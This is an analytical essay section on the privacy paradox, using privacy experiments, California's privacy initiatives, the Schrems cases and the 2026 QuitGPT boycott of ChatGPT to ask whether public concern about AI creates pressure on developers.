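The law professor Daniel Solove takes the point about general and specific questions further and denies that there is any inconsistency to explain. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, Solove (2021) argues that people who give up their data for a small discount don't thereby show that they place little value on privacy. He is answering commentators who draw that conclusion and then infer that privacy laws must be protecting privacy too much.

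Solove argues that a shopper who tells a store her income has judged that this store is unlikely to harm her with that information. She can think so and still believe that privacy is very important. She may also value privacy more for other people than for herself. Solove compares her to someone who values the right to vote but stays home because the local election isn't competitive. On his account, her survey answer and her purchase can't contradict each other, because the answer is about how much privacy matters and the purchase is about how dangerous one disclosure looks.

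Solove illustrates the argument with a quiz about a woman who tells an online bookstore the name of her favorite book in return for a $1 discount. He concludes only that, on that day and with that store, the risk seemed smaller to her than the discount. Her choice doesn't show that she values privacy, her own privacy, or the privacy of her personal data at $1. It doesn't even show that she values the information about that book at $1, because she would want much more if the book were a fierce attack on her employer and her boss were the one asking.

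The same reasoning changes what the Berlin DVD experiment means. The stores had to follow European data protection law, so the buyers may have thought revealing their income was fairly safe. Solove adds that if strict laws make it safer to hand over data, people will hand it over for less. Low prices for personal data might then result from good regulation, and it would be perverse to cite them as a reason to repeal the regulation.

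The best objection is that the gap sometimes remains when the attitude is specific. Solove himself describes a study in which Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler asked people how intrusive they found Gmail's automated scanning of their email. The average rating was 7.63 out of 10. Yet only about 35% were willing to pay anything for an email service that didn't scan, and the median offer among those people was $15 a year. The rating and the offer concern the same practice and the same data, so nobody has generalized from one context to another. The same difficulty arises with the students who predicted, item by item, what they would disclose to a market researcher and then disclosed more.

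Solove's partial reply is that a person can find a practice intrusive without thinking it dangerous, and can also refuse to pay for protection that she thinks a company owes her for free. The second seems quite likely with email. But the reply needs a new reason for every case in which people don't act. And if a general value never commits anyone to a particular choice, it's hard to see what evidence could count against it.

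His argument is much stronger about law than about pressure on developers. He points out that if a study found the average person would stop criticizing the government for $10, nobody would conclude that free speech is worth $10. But an organizer can accept this and still have no reason to expect anyone to cancel a subscription, because a sincerely held value puts no pressure on a seller if it doesn't affect what people buy.

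### When people can see the difference

Most shoppers in the privacy experiments could see what information a store asked for but not what it would do with it. *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, by Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007), describes an experiment in which one group could see both. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University invited people in Pittsburgh to try a new shopping search engine. Each person received $45, used their own credit card to buy a pack of batteries and a vibrator from real merchants, and kept the money left over. The researchers arranged the top results so that better privacy came with a higher price, about 25 cents more at each step.

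One group saw only the merchants and their prices. A second group also saw a row of green boxes beside some merchants and was told that the boxes rated their privacy policies. A third group saw the same boxes but was told that they rated accessibility for people with impaired vision, which, according to an earlier survey, hardly affected people's purchases. If the third group had also paid extra, that would have meant buyers were drawn to the boxes themselves rather than to the privacy ratings.

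People who saw privacy ratings paid an average of 59 cents extra for the batteries and 62 cents extra for the vibrator, on items that cost about $15, while the third group didn't pay extra. Without ratings, around four in five buyers took the cheapest offer. In the version of the study published in a journal four years later, 47.4% of those who saw privacy ratings bought their batteries from a high-privacy site, compared with 5.6% of those who saw no boxes, according to INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011). For the vibrator, 33.3% of those who saw ratings bought from a high-privacy site, compared with none of those who saw no boxes.

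This is good evidence that people will pay a little for privacy when they can compare it as easily as they compare prices, but it's weaker evidence about the general public. Tsai and colleagues had only 16 people in each group and had screened out the one in eight applicants who saw little or no risk in shopping online. Participants were also spending money the researchers had just given them. The cheapest merchant came first on the list, so some of the people who saw no ratings may have chosen it to finish quickly rather than to save 60 cents.

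The lack of ratings in the Berlin experiment is a likelier explanation for the different results than the idea that privacy is worth more than 60 cents and less than a euro. The Berlin students knew which details each store wanted but had no ratings to help them judge what might happen to that information. People choosing a chatbot are more like the Pittsburgh shoppers without ratings, because they can see the price but not how carefully the developer tests its models.

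Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, thinks that missing information accounts for most of the supposed privacy paradox. In the experiment behind *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, he offered 357 people online a $7 Starbucks gift card if they let him publish their name and favorite Starbucks drink on a website, or a $5 card if they didn't. They could choose at once or wait a week for more details about the website. Cofone reasoned that people who fear giving in to temptation would pay to lock in their choice early, and that people who lack information would pay to wait.

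When both options were free, 22% waited. When waiting cost a dollar, 14% did. When choosing at once cost a dollar, 61% waited. Cofone concludes that people want information more than they want protection from temptation, but the experiment only slightly supports this. The drop from 22% to 14% isn't statistically significant. The jump to 61% is, but everyone's card arrived at the same time whatever they chose, so the people who waited earned an extra dollar for answering one email, and plenty of them would have done that without thinking about privacy.

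In the group that could wait for free, 30 of the 119 members took the $5 card at once. A quarter of the group therefore gave up $2 to keep their name and a coffee order off an obscure website, even though Cofone had picked this information because it was harmless. Some of the thirty may just have distrusted the website, but that is also a privacy concern, and they paid to act on it.

### Changing the starting point

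How much people will pay for privacy also depends on what they have to begin with. Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein showed this with gift cards in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013). One card was worth $10 and kept the holder's purchases anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link purchases to the holder's name. Some people started with the $10 card and others with the $12 card, and everyone could trade for the other card, so both groups had the same choice. About half of those who started with the $10 card kept it, while only about a tenth of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity.

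Other participants started with neither card and picked one from a list. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* reports that 57.8% took the $12 card when the $10 card was listed first, and 73.3% did when the $12 card was first. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, typically about 2.9 times as much. In the gift card research, the ratio for privacy was 5.47. An economist who ran only one version of this experiment could conclude that people value privacy highly or hardly at all, depending on the version.

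With AI, people mostly start without the protection they say they want. They already have chatbots on their phones, and a campaign asks them to give something up to be safer. The gift card results suggest that this is harder than getting people to keep protection they already have. More speculatively, they also suggest that people might give up much more to keep an existing AI safety rule than to get a new one.

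In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, users who didn't want to be tracked had to find the right setting and turn it off. Now they tap either "Allow" or "Ask App Not to Track", so refusing takes as much effort as agreeing.

Estimates of how many people agreed to tracking vary widely. Flurry, a mobile analytics firm, estimated that about 4% of US users allowed it in the first weeks. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising for app makers, reported rates closer to 40% among people who had seen the prompt. Neither figure measures opinion reliably, because each firm could observe only the apps that carried its software, and people who allow a favorite game to track them may refuse a shopping app. By either estimate, though, most people refused. Meta, whose advertising relied on this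 kind of tracking, told investors in early 2022 that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion that year.

That is large-scale pressure, and people could apply it with a tap, without quitting Facebook. The result rules out the idea that people had been indifferent to tracking all along. Many had left it on because turning it off meant searching for a setting. A skeptic can fairly reply that the prompt shows what people prefer when protection takes almost no effort, which was never really in dispute, and that Apple held the power and had its own commercial reasons for using it.

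### Resignation

People may stop trying where no such button exists. Communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow called this "digital resignation" in 2019. Resigned people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to, and Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling. Solove considers resignation rational, because thousands of organizations hold and combine personal data and nobody could learn enough to manage them all. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, add that even the most concerned people have to use services that require disclosure, because so much of work and social life now happens through them.

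Resigned people and indifferent people behave the same way until they get an option that works, which only the resigned people take. The Apple prompt matters to the argument because so many people refused so soon after refusing became easy, which looks more like pent-up preference than indifference. Until such an option arrives, however, a company loses no more money from resigned customers than from contented ones.

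How much of the inaction on AI comes from resignation depends on which AI people mean. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who told the Associated Press that he can't do anything to control self-driving trucks, doesn't buy them, so he has no purchase to withhold. Someone whose employer screens applicants with AI, or whose search engine puts an AI answer above the links, is in much the same position. For people like these, the lack of a choice explains inaction very well.

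This view explains less about a person who pays for a chatbot every month and could easily switch. She may not have a rival to choose that differs in the way she cares about. If she fears that AI companies are racing one another toward something dangerous, moving her $20 to another company doesn't obviously help, so she may keep her subscription even though she is worried.

She may also not connect the product with the worry. *Me, Myself and AI*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, draws on interviews with 15 to 20 regular users of generative AI and attributes an apparent paradox to their having little real control. In its preliminary findings, many users think of AI as a "tool" rather than a platform, which may dull their concern about what happens to their data. The sample is tiny, but the distinction is plausible beyond privacy, since people rarely feel that using a tool supports an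 industry.

### How strong the link is

Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar (2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries and found an average correlation of −0.13, the stronger of the two averages from the privacy meta-analyses. Averages like this can't show whether becoming more worried changes what a person does, because worried people differ from others in many ways.

Dienlin, Masur and Trepte interviewed a representative sample of 1,403 Germans three times at six-month intervals. People who worried more about privacy than others shared slightly less information. People also shared slightly less than usual when they were more worried than usual. The second finding is more telling because it compares each person with themselves, so age, education and temperament can't explain it. Something else, such as a data leak in the news, could still have changed both their worry and their behavior at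 once.

The same survey found no sign that a rise in concern led to less sharing six months later. This may be the study's most discouraging finding for AI campaigns. If worry about AI works the same way, a frightening news story could change what people do that week but have no effect on what they do six months later.

The survey also fits the compatibility principle rather well. People with more general concern held substantially more negative attitudes toward sharing information, but they shared only slightly less. General concern seems to carry over more readily to opinions about a type of behavior than to the behavior itself.

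The link between concern and behavior is small but real, and it grows when people face a specific choice, can see how the options differ and can choose the safer one with little money or effort. That last condition is the least tested. The people who did protect themselves only had to pay 60 cents or two dollars or tap a screen, and none had to give up a product they relied on every day.

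## The view that organized minorities, not average opinion, produce pressure

A third view holds that pressure comes from a small group that cares intensely, organizes and finds a procedure that lets a few people force a company or legislature to respond. Studies of shoppers and survey questions try to explain what the typical worried person does, but on this view that person helps mainly by agreeing when someone asks. That agreement makes the small group risky to oppose. If this view is right, the 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival matter less than the most committed 1%.

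### People who care about one issue

Political scientists call such a group an issue public. Philip Converse introduced the idea in a 1964 essay, and Ryan and Ehlinger (2023), in *Issue Publics*, describe an issue public as a segment of voters whose attitudes on one topic have crystallized. For example, a hunter who follows every gun bill but has no opinion on farm subsidies belongs to the issue public for guns, not farming.

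People in an issue public behave differently from people who merely agree with them. *Government policy and citizen passion* (Krosnick, 1990) found that citizens who attach great personal importance to a policy issue tend to think about it often, see larger differences between candidates on it, choose presidential candidates because of it and rarely change their minds about it. It concluded that the American public contains many small issue publics and that most people belong to very few, depending on their self-interest, social identity and values.

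Ryan and Ehlinger used a new method to identify issue publics and found that they exist but are smaller and more particular than earlier scholars had assumed. This could explain why issues often seem to matter little in elections. If 3% of voters would switch parties over an issue and everyone else ignores it, a survey of the whole electorate will find almost no effect, yet 3% can decide a close race. Not everyone agrees that there are enough of these voters to affect elections. Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison concluded in 2020 that how important people say an issue is to them plays an insignificant role in how they vote.

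In Jain's poll, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, which gives a rough idea of the scale. These voters probably belong to several issue publics. A parent whose son confides in a chatbot, an illustrator who is losing commissions and someone worried about human extinction could all name AI as a top issue and want quite different laws.

Polls can miss an issue public too. The political scientist John Zaller argued in an influential book that people's survey answers largely follow political elites. He later wrote that the book understated the force of opinions that elites can't easily shape and that citizens may struggle to express to a pollster. In his revised account, political parties organize issue publics. This is a problem for people worried about AI, because 39% of adults trust neither party on the issue.

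### Why large groups struggle to organize

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a shared interest don't necessarily act together to promote it. His reason was the free-rider problem, which arises when a large number of people would benefit (Olson, "Collective Action," 2008). The same problem discourages a worried person from cancelling a chatbot subscription.

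A hypothetical privacy law shows how politics can favor a small group with large individual stakes. Suppose the law would be worth $20 to each of 39 million Californians and would cost ten companies $30 million each. Residents would gain $780 million in total, more than the $300 million the companies would lose. But if a resident's weekend of campaigning raises the law's chances by one in 100,000, that resident's expected gain is a fiftieth of a cent. A company that gives $200,000 to the opposition comes out ahead if the money lowers the law's chances by just 0.7 percentage points.

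Diffuse groups sometimes win, and there are three usual explanations. An entrepreneur may do the organizing because it brings her a career, an office or the satisfaction of winning. A patron may pay for everyone else. UC San Diego lecture notes on the free-rider problem describe a case in which one member gains enough from the result to justify paying the whole cost. Or an existing organization may take up the cause. Olson called this the "by-product" theory: people join a union or professional association for other reasons, and the organization then has the money and staff to lobby. He called groups with no such help the "forgotten groups", who suffer in silence.

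Large size may hinder a group less than Olson thought. The sociologist Pamela Oliver points out that large constituencies such as women and African Americans have produced much larger movements in the United States than small ones such as Armenian Americans. A demonstration needs a minimum number of people, not a majority. If a protest needs 50 people and one student in 200 will turn up, a university of 40,000 can hold one with 200 protesters, while a college of 2,000 would get only 10.

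Gunnar Trumbull argues that weak, diffuse groups have a political advantage, according to a review quoted in Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013). One possible reason is that a company doesn't want to be seen fighting millions of its own customers.

### How California got its privacy law

Alastair Mactaggart, who made his money in San Francisco real estate, had no background in privacy. According to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?*, a Google engineer told him at a party that Americans would freak out if they knew how much Google knew about them. Mactaggart started researching the problem in January 2016 and decided that the ordinary legislative process was unlikely to fix it.

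The reasoning Mactaggart (2019) gave a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart* is close to the third view. He suspected that Californians had accepted companies' "take it or leave it" terms but liked them no more than he did. If he could get a simple question on the ballot, he thought, "it might be impossible to spend enough money to defeat it." He was betting that people who accepted such terms every day would vote against the companies that set them.

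California citizens can put a proposed law to a statewide vote by gathering enough signatures, which in 2018 meant 365,880. Between January and May, Mactaggart's campaign collected about 629,000, equal to roughly 1.6% of the state's residents. The campaign had to seek out signers, and it spent $1.63 million on collecting signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 24, Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*. Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)* lists the campaign's total funds as $3.05 million, 98% of which came from Mactaggart.

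He doesn't quite fit the patron in the lecture notes. His own data couldn't plausibly have been worth close to $3 million to him, so he must have been paying for something besides his own protection. Olson's arithmetic describes most people well, but a campaign may need only one wealthy person whom it doesn't describe.

The companies organized early. Seven donors, including Facebook, AT&T and Verizon, each gave $200,000 to an opposition committee, which raised a total of $2.15 million. CapRadio (2018) reports talk of a $100 million campaign. In March 2018, news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Facebook stopped funding the opposition in April, and the $100 million campaign never happened. Evan Low, who represented Silicon Valley in the state Assembly, told CapRadio that some companies wanted to fight, some wanted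 to compromise, and others thought it wasn't their battle. Companies, too, seem able to free-ride on one another.

State officials confirmed on June 25 that the measure had enough signatures, and Mactaggart had until June 28 to withdraw it. He offered to do so if lawmakers first passed something similar. They had a strong reason to accept. If voters passed the initiative, amending it would take 70% of the votes in both houses, while amending an ordinary law would take only a simple majority, according to Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline*. The companies would also have found an ordinary law much easier to weaken.

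The Assembly passed the California Consumer Privacy Act by 69 votes to 0 and the Senate by 36 to 0, Capitol Weekly reports. The governor signed it on June 28, less than two hours after it cleared the Assembly. Legislators voted for it without enthusiasm. During the debate, Assemblyman Jim Wood defined extortion for his colleagues and said it was happening that week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018).

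The bill's history is the best evidence that the initiative, rather than public opinion by itself, made lawmakers act. The bill, AB 375, began as a proposal on internet providers' privacy practices. According to Plural Policy, which tracks legislation, the Senate shelved it in September 2017 and took it up again on June 21, 2018, a week before the deadline. The Cambridge Analytica scandal came in between and surely helped, but lawmakers let three months pass after it before rewriting the bill in a week.

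The soda and paint industries also used ballot measures to win concessions from lawmakers that week. The soda industry had spent more than $7 million gathering signatures for a measure that would have made all local taxes harder to pass. It withdrew the measure when lawmakers agreed to ban new local soda taxes for 12 years. Public health groups took no part in the negotiations. Paint manufacturers dropped their initiative after lawmakers shelved three bills aimed at them. The tactic works for whoever can pay for the signatures, so AI campaign groups that copy Mactaggart should expect AI companies to copy him too.

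### What the voters did in 2020

Mactaggart soon decided that he had conceded too much in the deal. A late change to the bill let companies keep passing data to one another under contracts that called the recipient a "service provider", and in 2019 technology companies backed a series of bills to weaken the law further. Accounts differ on how far they succeeded. *Another California Data Privacy Law*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2020), calls the law "watered down". *Californians* (Goldman 2020), a law professor's attack on the whole project, describes the changes made after the law passed as modest. Media Alliance's *California Voters Get Say on Data Privacy Law* (2020) says that most of the hostile amendments failed. The larger concessions seem to have come in the June 2018 bargain.

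He returned with a second initiative, Proposition 24, and this time he let it go to a vote.

| | 2018 initiative (withdrawn) | 2018 law | Proposition 24 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When consumers can sue | Any violation | Certain data breaches | Certain data breaches |
| Public enforcement | Existing public agencies | State attorney general | A new privacy agency and the attorney general |
| Changing the law | 70% of both houses | Simple majority | Simple majority, but only to further the law's purpose |

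California's Proposition 24 is a rare case in which stated support can be compared with a result. In a March 2019 poll, 94% of likely voters favored laws requiring companies to get permission before sharing personal information, according to ACLU of Northern California's *California Voters Overwhelmingly Support Stronger Consumer Privacy Protections, New Data Shows*. In July 2020, the Yes on Prop 24 (2020) campaign read the measure's ballot label to 605 likely voters, and 81% were in favor. Another campaign poll, released in October, found 77% in favor and 11% against, Law360 reports. In November, 56.2% voted yes.

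Advocates paid for all of these polls, and the 2019 question described a stronger law than the one on the ballot. Some of the no votes came from people who wanted more privacy. The ACLU of Northern California opposed the measure because it let companies charge more to people who refused to share their data, and still let them sell data until a customer told them to stop. Mary Ross, who had run the 2018 campaign with Mactaggart, led the opposition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, stayed neutral. Even so, a fall of more than 20 points between the last poll and the vote is large.

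The drop in support for Proposition 24 is more striking because opponents spent so little to defeat it. By mid-October the opposition committee had raised only $20,000 against more than $5 million from Mactaggart, and the online advertising industry had given nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With Prop. 24, California is trying to rewrite the rules* (2020). An industry spokesman said that companies were busy surviving the pandemic. If support could shrink that much without a serious opposition campaign, a $100 million campaign might well have beaten the 2018 initiative, and Mactaggart's threat may have worked partly because nobody made him take it to a vote.

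Organized minorities also decide what the majority gets. The 94% had said that companies should ask permission first, but the law followed Mactaggart's preference for letting people opt out. He may have been right. He preferred an opt-out partly because he feared that courts would strike down a permission rule and partly because he wanted one browser setting that would refuse for every site at once.

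### One complaint in Europe

Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, needed even less from the public. In 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how US agencies were collecting data. Schrems then complained to the Irish data protection authority, which oversaw Facebook's European subsidiary, that American law didn't protect the information Facebook was sending to its US servers. The authority rejected the complaint as "frivolous and vexatious", according to NDTV's *Schrems*. It relied on a 2000 European Commission decision that US companies following the voluntary Safe Harbour principles protected data adequately.

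Schrems went to court in Ireland, and the Irish judges asked the European Union's highest court whether the Safe Harbour decision prevented the authority from examining his complaint. In its *Judgment in Case C-362/14* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it didn't, and struck down the decision. The Safe Harbour principles bound companies but not US agencies, and Europeans had no legal remedy if those agencies read their data. Thousands of companies had relied on Safe Harbour. In July 2020, in a second case involving Schrems, the court struck down its replacement, Privacy Shield.

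Schrems did this without a boycott or an election, and without having to persuade any Facebook users to leave. He needed a right that was already in European law, an authority that had to answer him and, by his own account, Snowden's disclosures. Courts can enforce protections that lawmakers have already written, so this route is much less useful to people who want AI rules that don't exist yet.

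### Law without new habits

California adopted privacy rules although consumers had hardly changed their behavior. The initiative frightened lawmakers without anyone having to leave Facebook, and voters who supported Proposition 24 could keep using the same products. Habits changed little afterwards, and Goldman complains that most Californians don't know about their new rights and haven't used them. An analyst in 2017 who had studied only the Berlin shoppers and the MIT students might have predicted that no such law was coming, but one came within a year.

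So weak consumer behavior is poor evidence against a future law, though it would be a mistake to infer from California that one will pass. The state had a procedure that many others lack, a patron willing to spend millions, and a well-timed scandal. Voters also had little reason to think they would personally lose anything under the law, which may not be true of a law that delays better chatbots.

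Majority support has achieved much less in Washington. Pew found in 2023 that 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data. A general federal privacy bill had cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 the year before, but the full House never voted on it. One obstacle was California's leaders, who objected that the bill would override their state's stronger law. Ozer (2025) describes a five-decade American experiment with procedural safeguards that were too weak, and argues that technology companies are now reusing the same tactics against AI rules.

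Congress's failure to pass a privacy law is evidence against the expectation that large majorities eventually get their way. The third view roughly predicts this failure, because there is no national ballot initiative and opponents can stop a bill at any of several stages. Californians and other Americans probably felt much the same about privacy, but the result differed where the procedure did. This comparison helps answer the objection that the third view can't be proved wrong because it can explain any result by whether a suitable procedure was available. Local votes on data centers in November 2026 used a procedure similar to California's.

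Organized minorities can also apply pressure without ballots. Accountable Tech's *In the News* carries a report on an alliance of little-known advocacy groups that persuaded five states to pass laws protecting children online, largely by bringing lawmakers the stories of parents and children whom social media had harmed. These families look very much like an issue public, and the advocacy groups organized them.

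It is hard to establish whether privacy laws changed what companies do. Schneier noted in May 2020 that he hadn't seen much enforcement of the California law, but the attorney general couldn't begin enforcing it until July. Goldman cites a government-funded study that put the cost of compliance at $55 billion. He concedes that the law might have improved companies' practices even if customers never used their rights, but he knew of no study that had measured this. Mactaggart told the Senate committee that Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, had changed "nothing" about how the giant platforms track people across other companies' sites. He had a reason to be harsh, since he was promoting his own law as the better model, but his explanation is specific enough to take seriously. He said Google made publishers that relied on it ask their readers for consent on Google's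 behalf, and most readers clicked "I agree".

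## Does concern change which AI products people use?

Worry about AI has not kept Americans away from chatbots. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports on a May 2026 poll of American adults by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. It found that 65% had used a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. In the same poll, 69% said AI would weaken bonds between people, and 64% agreed that it would undermine people's sense of purpose.

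At least 34% of adults used a chatbot that week despite expecting AI to weaken human bonds. That minimum assumes that all of the 35% who hadn't used one shared the expectation. It amounts to just over half of weekly users, and the true share is almost certainly higher, because non-users are unlikely to have been unanimous. Many users also had misgivings about their own habits. About half felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy, 39% said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. Most still said something positive about their use, such as that it had helped them learn something new.

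Chatbot use has also grown while concern about AI has barely changed. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier and more than double the share when it first asked. Over much the same period, the share more concerned than excited about AI barely moved from 52%. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found high concern in August but also many regular users, some of whom ask chatbots about personal matters such as their health or household budget.

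*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. But organizers of a ChatGPT boycott say on their website that ChatGPT's users skew young. If they are right, the age group most pessimistic about AI is also overrepresented among ChatGPT's users.

Most people who don't use chatbots are uninterested rather than protesting. In Pew's survey, 51% of adults didn't use chatbots, and 60% of those non-users attributed this to lack of interest (The Next Web, 2026). Developers lose no revenue when people who never wanted a chatbot don't use one.

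These surveys show that worry doesn't keep most worried people away from AI products, but it could still have a smaller effect. A worried person might use a chatbot twice a week rather than every day, or choose one company's product over another's. A boycott in early 2026 gave people a reason to choose between companies.

### How the boycott began

QuitGPT began in January 2026 as a loose group of activists who wanted people to stop using ChatGPT. They were responding to public records showing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports Donald Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports a second grievance, that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) screened résumés with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model. At that point, about 17,000 people had signed a pledge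 saying they had cancelled their subscriptions or would.

QuitGPT's organizers, who describe themselves as democracy activists, listed many other complaints on their website in February, including OpenAI's plans for advertising, its data centers, ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users, and money spent on preventing states from regulating AI. The last complaint relates to AI governance, but the condition for ending the boycott was that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump, Republicans and a technology industry fund. That condition didn't mention safety testing or slower development.

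The website also suggested switching to Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or some smaller, more private services, and advised against Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information, the organizers say their first Instagram post got 20 million views. They also say the campaign fits the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman's remark that the most effective consumer boycotts are narrow and easy.

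### The weekend of the Pentagon deal

At the end of February, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave the campaign a much bigger story. Anthropic had a contract with the US military and wanted guarantees that nobody would use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use them for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology within six months. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal contained the same core limits that Anthropic had asked for (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

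Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, estimated that U.S. uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from Friday, February 27, to Saturday, February 28. This became the most quoted number of the boycott. If 10,000 people had deleted the app on Friday, a 295% rise would mean that 39,500 deleted it on Saturday. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone how many people left or what share of users they were.

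*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites a baseline from Sensor Tower: over the previous 30 days, uninstalls had changed by an average of 9% from one day to the next. *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (IBTimes UK, 2026) misreported this as an "average daily churn of 9 per cent", which would mean losing almost half of all users in a week. Lee's comparison of longer periods is more reliable. From February 28 to March 3, daily uninstalls averaged 200% above the previous 30 days, or three times the usual number.

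The effect on use was much smaller. The number of Americans who opened ChatGPT fell by 13% between Friday and Saturday, but it was only 2% lower than a week earlier, so much of the Saturday drop was probably the usual weekend decline. Visits to the website fell further, to 17% below the previous week. By Monday, the number of daily users worldwide was rising again.

Claude's rise was sharper, partly because it started from a small base. It reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday, and on Monday, for the first time, more Americans downloaded it than ChatGPT. But App Store rankings mainly reflect recent downloads, and Lee notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

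Some of Claude's new users probably came for reasons other than the boycott. Its US downloads rose by 37% on Friday, when the news was mostly about Anthropic's refusal, and by another 51% on Saturday, so some people may have been rewarding Anthropic rather than punishing OpenAI. Claude had also been climbing the app rankings since its Super Bowl advertisements in early February, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that it rose from 42nd place into the top ten after those advertisements and stayed there, but Sensor Tower's rankings put it more than 20 places below the top on February 22. If Sensor Tower is right, the Pentagon dispute could account for more of the rise.

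### Counting the people who left

In the week after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, the QuitGPT boycott campaign said that more than 2.5 million people had joined. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), this total included people who had cancelled a subscription, but also people who had only promised to give up the app or posted about the boycott online. The total could therefore include people who kept using ChatGPT.

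MediaPost reported that 1.5 million of the 2.5 million had cancelled paid subscriptions, while IBTimes UK reported that 1.5 million had signed a pledge to delete the app. The organizers later estimated that the movement had four and a half million supporters and that the campaign had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations of paid subscriptions, fewer than one for every twenty supporters. Many of the others presumably had no subscription to cancel. Psst.org didn't verify the estimate, and the organizers had good reason to make it high. They also said that uninstalls had risen by almost 600%, about twice Sensor Tower's figure for February 28.

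The website's total stood at four million in June. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the website's stated basis for that figure: signatures, "share counts on social media, and credible app usage data." Because the total draws on signatures and shares, it cannot be a count of people who left ChatGPT.

The boycott was small next to ChatGPT, which had roughly 900 million weekly users at the time. Even if all 2.5 million supporters had been weekly users and had left for good, ChatGPT would have lost 0.28% of its weekly users. Paying customers matter more to OpenAI, and Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, puts their number at about 50 million. He also imagines a drastic case in which 10 million users leave, including half a million paying customers. The table shows the revenue OpenAI would lose from three possible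 numbers of lost subscribers, at a price of $20 a month, and compares it with the $30 billion that Alberto says OpenAI was aiming for in 2026.

| Lost subscribers | Share of paying customers | Lost revenue per year | Share of the 2026 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (organizers' estimate) | 0.4% | $48 million | 0.16% |
| 500,000 (Alberto's drastic case) | 1% | $120 million | 0.4% |
| 1.5 million (MediaPost) | 3% | $360 million | 1.2% |

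The organizers also told Psst.org that their cancellations had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares didn't trade on any exchange, so the figure must come from a calculation rather than an observed fall.

Alberto considers how many people it would take to bring down ChatGPT, using a threshold from 2018 experiments by Damon Centola and colleagues. They had groups of 20 people settle on a shared convention, then planted people who pushed for a different one. The groups switched once the dissenters made up about a quarter of the members. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would have been 225 million people. Alberto admits that the comparison is loose, but it is probably looser than he allows, because a convention is useful when other people follow it, whereas a chatbot answers questions just as well after a user's friends have left. A developer might also change course long before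 it faces ruin, so putting pressure on OpenAI could take fewer people than destroying it.

### Whether they came back

ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, according to Sensor Tower figures cited in The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing*. Some of that increase is expected because ChatGPT's monthly users grew by 78% in the year to April. After adjusting for that growth, uninstalls per user were about 30% higher in April than a year earlier. In March they were two to three times as high as a year earlier, using the January and April growth rates as bounds. So the anger seems to have lasted for weeks rather than days, and then faded considerably.

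ChatGPT's total audience kept growing. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reported at the end of July that it had close to a billion weekly users. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 but missed that target before the boycott began. By early November, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up 200 million in two months, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). These are worldwide totals, so new users in India could easily hide a loss of subscribers in California.

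YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* (2026) used a panel of US email receipts to track 40,857 people who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025. Six months later, after the boycott's busiest period, 80.4% were still subscribed. People cancel subscriptions for many reasons, so without the same figure for an earlier six months, it's impossible to tell how many left in protest. YipitData also warns that it may have missed some cancellations, which would make the 80.4% too high.

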